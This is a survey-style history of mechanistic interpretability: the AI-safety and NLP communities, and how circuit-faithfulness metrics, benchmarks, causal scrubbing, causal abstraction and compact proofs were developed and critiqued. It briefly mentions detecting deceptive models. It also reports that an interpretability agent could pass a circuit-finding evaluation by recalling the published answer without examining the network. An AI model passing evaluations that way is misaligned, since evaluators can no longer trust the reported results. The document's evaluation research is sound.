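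The people did differ, as many of the newcomers came from outside NLP and some from outside machine learning. They often believed that language models posed an existential risk and that understanding the models better could reduce it. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in chat groups, or at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the alignment community argued against publishing at all, because the findings might help others build dangerous systems. Many NLP researchers did not know that this community was growing, and its members may have taken the NLP researchers' absence from the forums as a lack of interest.

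*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* analyses AI safety, the wider movement to which many of the newcomers belonged. It describes the movement as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and examines four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Forums and career programmes were also important in interpretability, though the paper is not specifically about that field. Since 2021 many people from outside machine learning have entered interpretability through MATS, which connects new researchers with mentors.

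According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, applications to MATS rose about 20-fold in three years, and much of the money for such programmes comes from a small circle of donors connected to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement. One of those donors, Coefficient Giving, is also the magazine's main funder. The separate system let researchers publish faster than academic venues did. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world". Safety researchers also had weaker reasons for avoiding academic venues. One that the AI professor David Krueger recorded in a 2023 list was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

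### Complaints about rediscovery

When the newcomers began publishing at academic conferences in 2023, NLP researchers complained that they were repeating old work. Jacob Andreas joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one paper had not engaged with a large body of research from the previous five years or so, including improved baselines.

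Most of the complaints that Saphra and Wiegreffe collected were social media posts, which show irritation more clearly than wasted work. The dates of some methods are stronger evidence of wasted work. Nanda had credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, but Vig and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues had both applied it to neural networks in 2020. Popular tutorials on mechanistic interpretability often began their reading lists in 2021 or 2022, so a newcomer who relied on them could easily miss the earlier papers. NLP researchers had also learned by 2019 that probes need proper baselines, and later used causal interventions to check the probes. Saphra and Wiegreffe heard the same criticism again of mechanistic researchers who used linear probes and sparse autoencoders without causal tests.

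Objections also came from the safety side. scasper, who wrote a series of forum posts criticising mechanistic interpretability in AI safety, discussed the safety community's work on polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Replying to a post which argued that restating old ideas in new terms can be productive, scasper agreed, but thought that in this case it had produced "generational confusion and insularity".

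But some of the newcomers' work was new. NLP researchers had described what individual attention heads do, while the research on induction heads explained how pairs of heads work together. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that this excited the older community.

### The label spreads

NLP researchers increasingly called their own work mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who come from that community, described this trend under the heading "We are all mechanistic now" and gave mostly practical reasons for it: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Alexander Rush of Cornell Tech had said that researchers who had not yet started a PhD were most excited by mechanistic interpretability.

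The two groups shared a label but still mostly met separately. BlackboxNLP invited mechanistic researchers to a panel in 2023, where Nanda conceded that they had not made much effort with specialist NLP venues. A year later, Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote in their slides that members of the mechanistic community still rarely attended those venues, despite outreach. More NLP researchers went the other way and spoke at mechanistic workshops. By 2026 the groups were also writing their history together. In a survey with NLP researchers among its senior authors, Barez and colleagues write that scattered communities had increasingly converged under the term, and they count work from as early as 1986 as part of the field's past.

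The forum post *What did “scheming” and “mech interp” mean pre-2023?* (2026) warned newcomers that "mechanistic interpretability" used to mean reverse engineering a network's mechanisms, and now covers any use of weights or activations to understand, explain or predict behaviour. The post quotes a similar definition from Google DeepMind, whose researchers noted that the field had no consensus on the definition and have since treated the label as unimportant. People who still want to reverse engineer networks now often call their work "ambitious" mechanistic interpretability.

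The post described the change as reasonable but gave an example of the confusion it can cause. A reader in 2026 may find an old claim that mechanistic interpretability would let people detect a deceptive model. Its writer may have been imagining a model whose computations researchers had translated into understandable parts. A reader who knows only the new meaning could think the claim was about probes, which are far easier to build but reveal much less.

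One commenter asked whether people really used "mechanistic" for linear probes that have nothing to do with mechanisms, which the commenter said would be "perverse". Someone replied "Yep" and linked to the posters from the 2026 ICML workshop. The commenter also wanted to reserve "ambitious" for explaining every step from raw input to final output, close to the complete causal path that Geiger and colleagues had asked for.

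That workshop's organisers had set few limits on its scope. *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* (Lee and Arcuschin Moreno) defined the field as "the study of how neural networks function", without mentioning reverse engineering, circuits or causes. The call for papers in *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2026) invited both finished and unfinished work on all aspects of the subject, including methods, tools, applications, evaluations and theory. The organisers also planned a debate between researchers with ambitious aims and those with more pragmatic ones, so they expected participants to disagree about what the field was for.

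### What the newcomers brought

Saphra and Wiegreffe criticise the confusion, but they credit the mechanistic community with making interpretability popular and bringing in energy and resources. The ICML workshop in 2026 was the third in a series, and over 600 people had attended the second, at NeurIPS in 2025. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a forum study from 2026, counted preprints that matched terms such as "mechanistic interpretability", "sparse autoencoders" and "probing", and found about 34 in 2020 and 657 in 2025. Part of that rise may come from relabelling, since the count now includes papers that would once have been called simply "interpretability".

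The evidence on money is less clear. Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote that charities linked to effective altruism had given millions for mechanistic interpretability. *A genealogy of AI safety* found only about $1 million in grants specifically for interpretability. Its figure covers individually listed grants, so it would miss the salaries of researchers at companies such as Anthropic, and it counts training programmes separately. It also lists six interpretability startups, including Goodfire and Transluce, and describes 2024 as a record year for new safety organisations. Much of the money may therefore have come through companies rather than grants.

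It is harder to say how much of this growth the loose definition caused. Public interest in language models rose sharply over the same years and would probably have drawn students to interpretability whatever it was called. The loose definition did make it easier for NLP researchers to join, because they could adopt the label without changing their methods. Requiring a complete causal path would have excluded most of them, along with most of the early mechanistic researchers.

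Saphra and Wiegreffe also saw a risk in depending on the alignment community, where some people already doubted that mechanistic interpretability was worth doing. They warned that if that community lost interest, many researchers might leave and some funding could disappear.

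## Three tests for a circuit and their later history

A researcher who claims to have found a causal mechanism must still show that it is the right one and that nothing important is missing. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) proposed faithfulness, completeness and minimality as criteria for this, and applied them to a circuit they had found in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Researchers have since tested that circuit so often that its history is a good illustration of how the criteria fared.

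### Indirect object identification

Wang and colleagues studied how the model continues unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary". John is the subject and Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives something. They generated the sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and items. Across 100,000 sentences, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 points higher than the wrong name's, a difference that makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of cases.

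A person could solve the task by listing the names, discarding any that appears twice and giving the one left. Wang and colleagues concluded that three main groups of attention heads do much the same. Duplicate token heads detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where they make the name mover heads attend less to "John". The name mover heads then attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. Of the circuit's four smaller groups, two help detect the repetition, one lowers the correct name's logit, and one consists of backup heads that normally do little.

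The circuit contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, or 18%. Wang and colleagues instead counted each head separately at every word position, and by that count the circuit makes up only 1.1% of the total. They left the blocks of neurons out of their analysis, although the model could not do the task when they disabled all the blocks after the first layer.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

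To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the activation of every head outside it with an average over similar sentences that mention three different people. The average preserves what these sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name should come next, but not which name occurred twice. They wrote F(M) for the right name's average lead in the full model M, and F(C) for its lead when only the circuit C runs normally. A circuit is faithful if

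|F(M) − F(C)|

is small. The gap was 0.46, so F(C) = 3.56 − 0.46 = 3.10, and 3.10/3.56 = 0.87. The circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. The criterion has no pass mark, and the forum post *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* paraphrases it as requiring a small gap "for some definition of small".

A faithful circuit can still leave out much of what the model uses. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, and either is enough for the task. C₁ alone would be perfectly faithful, but someone who knew only about C₁ would wrongly expect the model to fail without it. Wang and colleagues had met a real case of this. When they disabled all the name mover heads, the right name's lead fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. For a circuit to be complete, they required

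|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

to be small for every subset K of the circuit, where C \ K means the circuit without K. In the example, removing C₁ from the circuit leaves nothing, while the model still works through C₂, so the gap is large and C₁ is incomplete.

Because 26 heads have more than 67 million subsets, Wang and colleagues tested only a sample. Random subsets and whole groups of heads produced small gaps. But when they built subsets one component at a time, choosing each to widen the gap, they reached a gap of 3.09, almost as large as the full model's lead.

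Minimality guards against unnecessary parts. For each component v, there has to be some subset K of the other components for which

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

is large. K is there because a redundant head makes no difference until its substitutes are gone. Every component passed, though for some the effect was only about 1% of the model's lead.

Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that lower the right name's logit. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, which put it within 3% of the full model and closer than the circuit they proposed. It was much less complete when they removed random subsets or whole groups of heads, although the more thorough search found similarly large gaps in both circuits. Anyone who measured faithfulness alone would have preferred the simpler circuit and missed the backup heads.

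Wang and colleagues then used their explanation to predict that the model, if it relies on detecting repeated names, should struggle when both names occur twice. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% before. When the extra mention was of John instead, the rate was 0.4%. Olah and colleagues had asked for falsifiable claims of this kind, though Wang and colleagues admitted that someone could have found these sentences without knowing about the circuit.

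### How the ablation changes the score

The figure of 87% depends on how Wang and colleagues ran the test as well as on the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identified six choices that a researcher has to make:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into heads or single neurons
- whether to replace the output of a component or only a connection between two components
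- what to put in its place
- whether to do this at every word position
- whether to damage a normal run or repair a corrupted one
- whether to do this to the circuit or to everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections at particular word positions, but tested it by replacing the output of whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead replaced connections at those positions, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. The score fell when they replaced activations at every position, or when they used activations from a single other sentence instead of an average. Automatic methods for finding circuits often ignore word positions. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) tried to address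 this in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*.

Averaging the leads across sentences before computing the score can give a different result from scoring each sentence and averaging the scores. Suppose the right name leads by 4 points on one sentence and 0.5 on another in the full model, and by 3 and 1 in the circuit. The average leads are 2.25 and 2, which gives a score of 89%. Scoring each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged the leads first. Miller and colleagues found that scoring each sentence first gave the same circuit a much higher result, with some sentences reaching tens of thousands of per cent, as can happen when the full model's lead is close to zero. A good average can therefore combine sentences where the circuit's lead is larger than the full model's with others where it is smaller.

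Some of these choices have a right answer. Miller and colleagues argue that if a researcher describes a circuit as a set of connections, the test should replace connections. Other choices depend on what the researcher wants to explain. Replacing activations with zeros also removes the information that a name should come next, so a circuit that passes has to include whatever makes the model produce a name. Replacing them with averages keeps that information, so the circuit only has to choose between names.

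Miller and colleagues demonstrated this on a tiny transformer whose correct circuit was supposedly known. A tool called Tracr had produced its weights directly from a short program that calculates the share of letters so far that are x. One connection carries only the letters' positions, which are the same for every input. Replacing its activation with zeros breaks the program, but replacing it with the activation from another input changes nothing, so whether the connection belongs to the circuit depends on the ablation. In 2023 Conmy and colleagues had tested three automatic methods on this model and one other, and none fully recovered the expected circuits. Those circuits were based on replacing activations with zeros, while the methods used activations from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues used the same type of ablation for both and adapted two of the methods to work on connections,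 all three methods recovered the circuits perfectly.

### Statistical tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues turned the criteria into statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), because a faithfulness score has no natural pass mark. The three strict tests were for equivalence, independence and minimality. For equivalence, the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half of the inputs. For independence, the model's performance without the circuit should be unrelated to its normal performance. For minimality, removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing a randomly added one.

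| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated pattern) | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring (completing Python documentation) | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object identification | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than (choosing a later year) | fail | fail | fail |

The two circuits that failed every test are the ones from GPT-2 small. The induction and docstring circuits come from toy transformers, and the Tracr circuits come from hand-written programs.

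Failing the equivalence test is weak evidence against a circuit, because one that was 1% weaker than the model on every input would also fail. The minimality result is more informative. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the indirect object circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. This does not contradict Wang and colleagues' earlier finding that every component mattered, because they tested components rather than connections and could first disable other components, chosen so that the one being tested would look important.

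Shi and colleagues also ran easier tests, in which the circuit only had to beat random ones. The indirect object circuit was more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, and removing it did more harm than removing a random circuit of the same size. So the heads that Wang and colleagues found do have a special role in the task, even if the circuit is incomplete and includes unnecessary parts. But the amount of harm was a poor measure of the circuit's quality, because disabling the circuit by replacing its activations with ones from altered inputs hurt performance more than disabling the entire model that way.

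### A benchmark with two kinds of faithfulness

By 2025 researchers had many automatic methods for finding circuits but no common way to compare them. In *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark), Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) wrote that the metrics for circuits were "largely not standardized". They found that researchers used "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some wanted to find the components that help a model do a task, while others wanted every component that affects the task, including those that make performance worse. Many studies mixed the two goals.

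The benchmark covers indirect object identification, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. It uses four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 70 times as many parameters. It also standardizes some of the choices that Miller and colleagues had listed. Every input comes with predetermined altered versions that supply the replacement activations. Researchers submit their results for scoring on hidden test data.

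In the track for circuits, Mueller and colleagues define faithfulness as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the right answer's lead, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. If the lead is 4 in the full model, −2 with everything replaced and 2.5 in the circuit, then f = 4.5/6 = 0.75. Dividing the circuit's lead by the full model's, as Wang and colleagues did, would give 0.63.

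A method has to supply circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections upwards. If C_k is the circuit with a share k of the connections, the two scores are

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well circuits do the task, so higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far their behavior is from the model's, so 0 is best. If every circuit matched the model exactly, CPR would be 1 and CMD would be 0. If faithfulness were 0.5 over half the range of circuit sizes and 1.5 over the other half, CPR would still be 1 but CMD would be 0.5. Both scores also replace a separate test of minimality, because a method scores well by reaching high faithfulness with few connections, but completeness has no separate score.

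The best method overall was a form of attribution patching that uses integrated gradients, a technique from older work on saliency. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, instead of patching them one by one. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the best method's circuits had a CMD of 0.03, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. The simplest form of attribution patching also scored 0.03 when it used activations from altered inputs, but 0.29 when it used average activations. Mueller and colleagues expected this difference because the benchmark uses altered inputs.

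A method can get a low CMD without finding the right connections, so Mueller and colleagues also trained a small network to contain a known circuit for the same task. They scored how well each method ranked the circuit's connections above the others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The simplest attribution patching did slightly better with averages (0.78) than with altered inputs (0.73). Patching every connection individually had given the best CMD on GPT-2 small, 0.02, but scored only 0.28 on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this slow method may have scored poorly because they ran it on fewer examples. The evidence is limited because it comes from one small artificial network, but no other part of the circuit track has a known answer.

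The benchmark's other track concerns single variables inside a model, such as the digit carried in an addition. A researcher proposes which part of the model's activation stores the variable, and the test copies that part from one run to another. For example, the ones digits carry a 1 in 17 + 25 and nothing in 30 + 47, so if the researcher has found the carried digit, copying it from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. Methods that learn an alignment between the variable and the activations did best. When the variable was the answer to a multiple-choice question in Llama 3.1, they produced the expected output in 94% of cases on average, compared with 86% for selecting individual numbers from the activation and 80% for using features from sparse autoencoders. No method produced convincing evidence of a carried digit, and the models may not have one.

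### The 2025 shared task

The organisers of BlackboxNLP, the workshop of the older NLP community, based a competition on the benchmark. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that four teams entered ten methods, eight of them for finding circuits. The table compares three entries with two of the benchmark's own methods on indirect object identification. Qwen is the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5.

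| Method | CMD, GPT-2 small (lower is better) | CPR, GPT-2 small (higher is better) | CMD, Qwen | CPR, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching each connection individually | 0.02 | 2.30 | 0.49 | 1.21 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.02 | 1.63 |
| Entry that combines several methods | 0.03 | 2.43 | 0.02 | 1.88 |
| Entry that removes unstable connections | 0.02 | 1.89 | 0.01 | 1.71 |
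| Entry that scores whole paths | 0.02 | 2.24 | 0.57 | 0.35 |

Combining methods gave the best CPR scores, while removing connections whose effect changed sign between samples gave the best CMD scores. Arad and colleagues concluded that no method clearly won, because the best one seems to depend on the metric. The best method can also depend on the model, since the entry that scored whole paths did well on GPT-2 small but badly on Qwen.

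The two scores for a method cannot come from the same circuits. A CPR of 2.43 means that f averages about 2.43, so its average distance from a perfect match of 1 is at least about 1.43, yet the same method has a CMD of 0.03. The method must have selected one series of circuits to maximize task performance and another to match the model. The circuits behind the top CPR score would fail Wang and colleagues' faithfulness criterion, because they favor the right name over the wrong one by a much larger margin than the model does.

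The only team in the track for variables improved on the benchmark's best method by using more flexible functions. For identifying a city's continent in Llama 3.1, the average score rose from 75% to 84%. Arad and colleagues warned that such functions may be powerful enough to find variables that the model doesn't contain. Hewitt and Liang had addressed the same problem in probes with control tasks.

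### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) took a different approach in *Circuit Tracing*. They replaced a model's blocks of neurons with a trained substitute made of features that people can interpret more easily. They then drew an attribution graph, which shows how these features influence one another and the output on a single prompt.

On an 18-layer model, the substitute version chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers had left out the easiest cases by selecting only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Still, a version that disagrees half the time is a poor basis for explaining the original. For each prompt, they therefore corrected for the substitute's errors at every step and held the attention weights fixed. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original on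 that prompt.

The outputs therefore agree by construction, so faithfulness in Wang and colleagues' sense is useless as a test. Ameisen and colleagues instead use "mechanistic faithfulness" for how similarly the corrected version and the original respond when someone changes their activations. This is closer to what Jacovi and Goldberg meant by faithfulness, a match with the model's reasoning process rather than its output. In Ameisen and colleagues' experiments, the responses were generally consistent with the graphs, with some deviations.

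The graphs also have scores for replacement and completeness, which reflect how much of the influence on the output passes through features rather than through the errors added back. A graph can score well on completeness and still omit a backup mechanism, which a complete circuit in Wang and colleagues' sense would include. Some outside researchers have adopted the scores. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes plans to report both for graphs of Google's Gemma 2, using values from the public website Neuronpedia. Researchers also prune the graphs to make them readable. The default settings remove about nine tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the behaviour explained.

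Because the method holds attention fixed, the graphs don't show why a head attends to one word rather than another. In the central step of the indirect object circuit, the S-inhibition heads redirect the name movers' attention. An attribution graph could show "Mary" reaching the output, but not why the name movers attended to "Mary" rather than "John".

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested circuit tracing on the greater-than task, which GPT-2 small performs largely with blocks of neurons. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should complete the year with a number above 11. In 2023 Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found neurons that suppress years before the start of the war and promote later ones. Goodfire's substitute model predicted 59% of tokens correctly, and its graph contained relevant features, including several that respond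 just before the larger numbers in a sequence.

But the features did not behave like the neurons. The most influential feature for one of the predicted years promoted large numbers whatever the starting year, so it could favour 62 for a war that began in 1790. Another had an effect only when the war began between 1706 and 1714. Goodfire selected features using one prompt, whereas Hanna and colleagues combined many, which may explain some of the difference. The older account is also an uncertain standard, because its circuit failed all three of Shi and colleagues' strict tests. The replication shows that attribution graphs can find relevant parts of a known mechanism, but it doesn't establish which description of the model is more accurate.

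### A family of measures

From Wang and colleagues to the shared task, researchers mostly tested circuits by keeping part of the model, replacing the rest and comparing the result with the full model. DeYoung and colleagues' sufficiency score for text explanations applies the same logic to words instead of heads. Researchers therefore shared a general method as well as the word "faithfulness", but they did not agree on a single measure. Measures based on this method can rank the same circuits differently, and attribution graphs need other kinds of tests.

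Of the other two criteria, minimality remains mostly as a preference for small circuits. The main benchmark leaves out completeness, the test that the indirect object circuit failed most clearly. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) returned to completeness by distinguishing AND, OR and ADDER gates within circuits. An OR gate corresponds to Wang and colleagues' example of two circuits that are each enough on their own.

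Practice still varied in 2026. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of the model, at a given size, that best approximates the full model's output, rather than its preference between two answers. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) returned to indirect object identification and reported that GPT-2 small gets 79.7% of the prompts right. Mueller and colleagues had put the figure at 92%, and Wang and colleagues at 99.3%, because they counted only whether the right name beat the wrong one. The performance a circuit is supposed to reproduce therefore depends on the prompts and the scoring.

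The task's popularity has also made it less useful for testing AI agents that search for circuits. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which OpenAI's GPT-5 describes the published circuit and its main groups of heads, though it credits the work to Anthropic instead of Wang and colleagues. An agent that remembers the published circuit can report it without examining the network. In their survey, Barez and colleagues still saw a need for standardised evaluation and proposed a framework with five dimensions.

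## Formal tests of an explanation: causal scrubbing, causal abstraction and compact proofs

Wang and colleagues' faithfulness score measures whether the parts of a circuit are enough to perform a task, but not whether each part does what the researchers say it does. Between 2021 and 2024, three groups proposed tests of the whole explanation.

### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 forum post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, began with the complaint that researchers judged explanations by ad hoc methods. Redwood wanted something closer to the automatic tests that programmers run on software.

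The researcher first writes the hypothesis as a graph of simple steps and matches each step to a part of the network. Suppose a network reads three numbers. According to the hypothesis, part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B checks whether the second is, and part D checks whether at least one of them is. If the hypothesis is right, the third number should not affect the output.

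If the hypothesis is right, many activations are interchangeable. On the input (5, 6, 7), A's activation could come from (8, 0, 4), where the first number is also above 3. Anything the hypothesis leaves out can come from a random input. The procedure starts at the output and works backwards. It picks a random input on which D should give the same answer as before. For A, it then picks another input on which A should give the same answer as on the input just picked, and so on back to the start of the network. It makes all these swaps in a single run, so one output can depend on dozens of inputs. The network should still perform as well on average if the hypothesis is right. Redwood avoided replacing activations with zeros or averages because both remove variation that the network may depend on.

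The score is the share of performance that survives. The loss, a measure of error, sets the scale: the intact network's loss counts as 100%, and its loss when someone shuffles the correct answers at random counts as 0%. Suppose these are 3.0 and 5.0, and the loss after scrubbing is 3.4. Then

share recovered = (5.0 − 3.4) / (5.0 − 3.0) = 1.6 / 2.0 = 0.80

or 80%. If the loss after scrubbing were above 5.0, the share would be negative.

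Redwood tried the method on a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The researchers had traced its answer to three attention heads. Two seemed to check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds. The third seemed to check that the parentheses are nested correctly throughout. When the hypothesis also specified where the first two heads get their information, it recovered 88% of performance. Specifying this for only the third head recovered 84%, and specifying it for all three recovered 72%. A more detailed hypothesis allows more swaps, so it has more ways to fail.

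In a two-layer model, the simple account of how induction heads continue a repeated pattern recovered only 35% of performance. Redwood raised this to 86% by expanding the account to let the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one and to include several other pathways.

### False hypotheses that pass

A high score doesn't prove that a hypothesis is true. If two properties always occur together in the data, like being male and being a doctor in Lee and colleagues' example, inputs that match on one also match on the other. A hypothesis about either property would then pass the test.

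Causal scrubbing also accepts descriptions that are correct but vague. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hypothesis that part of a network sorts a list. The hypothesis passes whichever sorting method the network uses, so a reader who assumes the most obvious method may be wrong.

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* also gives an example of a false hypothesis that gets a perfect score. The task is to sum a list of numbers whose last entry is always 1 or −1. The model computes the correct sum but then adds 2, so its error is always 2. The false hypothesis is that the model ignores the last entry, so scrubbing replaces that entry at random. In a quarter of cases −1 replaces 1, which cancels the model's mistake and reduces the error to 0. In another quarter 1 replaces −1, and the error rises to 4. In the remaining half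 nothing changes. The average error is still 2, and with a baseline of 6 the hypothesis recovers (6 − 2)/(6 − 2) = 100%. Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at the score for each input instead of using averages. They say that this kind of cancellation is more likely when a model performs badly.

Redwood described a similar problem with components that work against a behaviour, such as the heads in GPT-2 small that lower the logit of the correct name. A hypothesis that leaves them out makes the rest of the circuit look better than it is, which can hide that other components are missing too. Redwood suggested letting an opponent add detail to a hypothesis wherever this would change the score most, so that a researcher could not gain by leaving things out.

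Some reasonable hypotheses are also hard to test with causal scrubbing. If a component represents a quantity such as length, a researcher might want to swap inputs of nearly equal length, but the method allows swaps only between exact matches. For a very specific hypothesis, the data may contain no second input that matches.

Middling scores were also hard to interpret. A few months after publication, one of the researchers regretted having thought they knew how to read the scores, and wrote, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." A score of 50% could mean that an explanation is mostly right but lacks some small factors, or that it is basically wrong.

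### Causal abstraction

Causal scrubbing uses swaps that should leave performance unchanged, whereas in causal abstraction researchers make swaps that should change the output and predict the new output. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) explained the idea in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z, each from 0 to 9.

The network might first add x and y, then add z to the result. To test this, a researcher picks a location L that might hold x + y. The researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3), but replaces the activation at L with its value when the input is (4, 5, 6). Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. It is activation patching with an exact prediction. If L holds x + y, the replacement changes the sum there from 3 to 9, and the network should answer 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6.

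One correct prediction is weak evidence that L holds x + y, because this swap would also give 12 (1 + 11) if L held y + z. Taking the activation from (4, 5, 9) would distinguish the two, since the answer would be 12 if L holds x + y and 15 if it holds y + z. Geiger and colleagues therefore required the prediction to be right for every pair of inputs, which here means a million pairs. The algorithm counts as a causal abstraction of the network only if both L and the location matched to z pass this test.

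Real networks rarely match the algorithm on every swap, so researchers now usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. If 900 of 1,000 swaps give the predicted sum, the accuracy is 0.9.

In 2021 Geiger and colleagues scored partial success differently, by finding the largest set of examples within which every swap worked. They applied this to BERT, an early transformer, trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. BERT was right on 88% of difficult test sentences, compared with 46% for a recurrent network. They hypothesized that a successful network works out how matching phrases relate, for example that every angry baker is a baker, and then combines these relations. For almost every step in this algorithm, they found a location in BERT where all swaps worked among a significant number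 of the 1,000 examples. The sets for the recurrent network were much smaller.

The experiment also showed an advantage of swaps over probes. Probes could read the relation between two phrases from nearly every location the researchers tried, and Hewitt and Liang's selectivity measure did not narrow down the locations. Swaps changed the output as predicted at only a few locations, so BERT seemed to use the information in few of the places where it was present.

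Researchers still had to guess where in the network to look. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* calls this a clear limitation, because someone who tests the wrong locations can miss a real structure. Geiger and colleagues later developed distributed alignment search, which uses training to learn which parts of a layer's activations match a variable. It maps the activations to a new list of numbers, swaps some of these numbers between inputs, and maps the result back. This lets it find a variable that is spread over many neurons. The original version allowed only rotations, a simple kind of linear mapping.

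In the addition example, causal scrubbing would replace the activation at L only with one from an input where x + y is also 3, such as (0, 3, 8), and the answer should stay at 6. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents causal abstraction as a common foundation for much of mechanistic interpretability, including activation patching, circuit analysis and causal scrubbing. Even so, *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-alonso and Zverev, 2023) compared causal scrubbing and causal abstraction with a third method and showed that each accepts some hypotheses that another rejects. In practice, both causal scrubbing and interchange interventions check only the network's output. An explanation that includes an imaginary step can therefore pass if neither that step nor the matching part of the network affects the output.

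### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, judged an explanation by what it lets someone prove. A person can prove how accurate a small network is without understanding it, by running it on every possible input, but this takes a great deal of computation. Knowing how the network works lets them skip most of those inputs.

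Gross and colleagues therefore looked at both the length of the proof, measured in calculations, and the accuracy it guarantees. Neither is enough alone, because a proof that the accuracy is at least 0% can be very short, and checking every input gives the exact accuracy without explaining anything.

The researchers trained 151 small transformers, from different random starting points, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one attention head and no MLP layers. Their average accuracy was 99.92%. Using standard methods, the researchers found that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so a number that is 3 larger than another gets about 41 times as much.

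They then wrote 102 proof strategies that used this explanation to different degrees. They had to assume that any part of the network a strategy left unexplained behaves in the worst possible way. This is much stricter than ablation with an average or random activation, but the guarantee covers inputs that nobody has tried. The table shows a few of the strategies. Its last column gives an estimate of how many more numbers are needed to describe the network's behaviour fully, so a lower figure means the proof uses more understanding.

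| Proof strategy | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Check only sequences with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,384 |
| Avoid checking every combination of three numbers | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,192 |
| The same, without one trick based on the explanation | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,192 |
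| Also simplify the attention calculation | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,096 |

The second strategy requires only a modest insight into the network, which is that it consists of a few separate paths. Gross and colleagues used this to prove that if the network handles certain simpler sequences correctly, it also handles the more varied ones built from the same numbers. This reduced the calculations by a factor of about four million and lowered the guaranteed accuracy by less than 5 percentage points.

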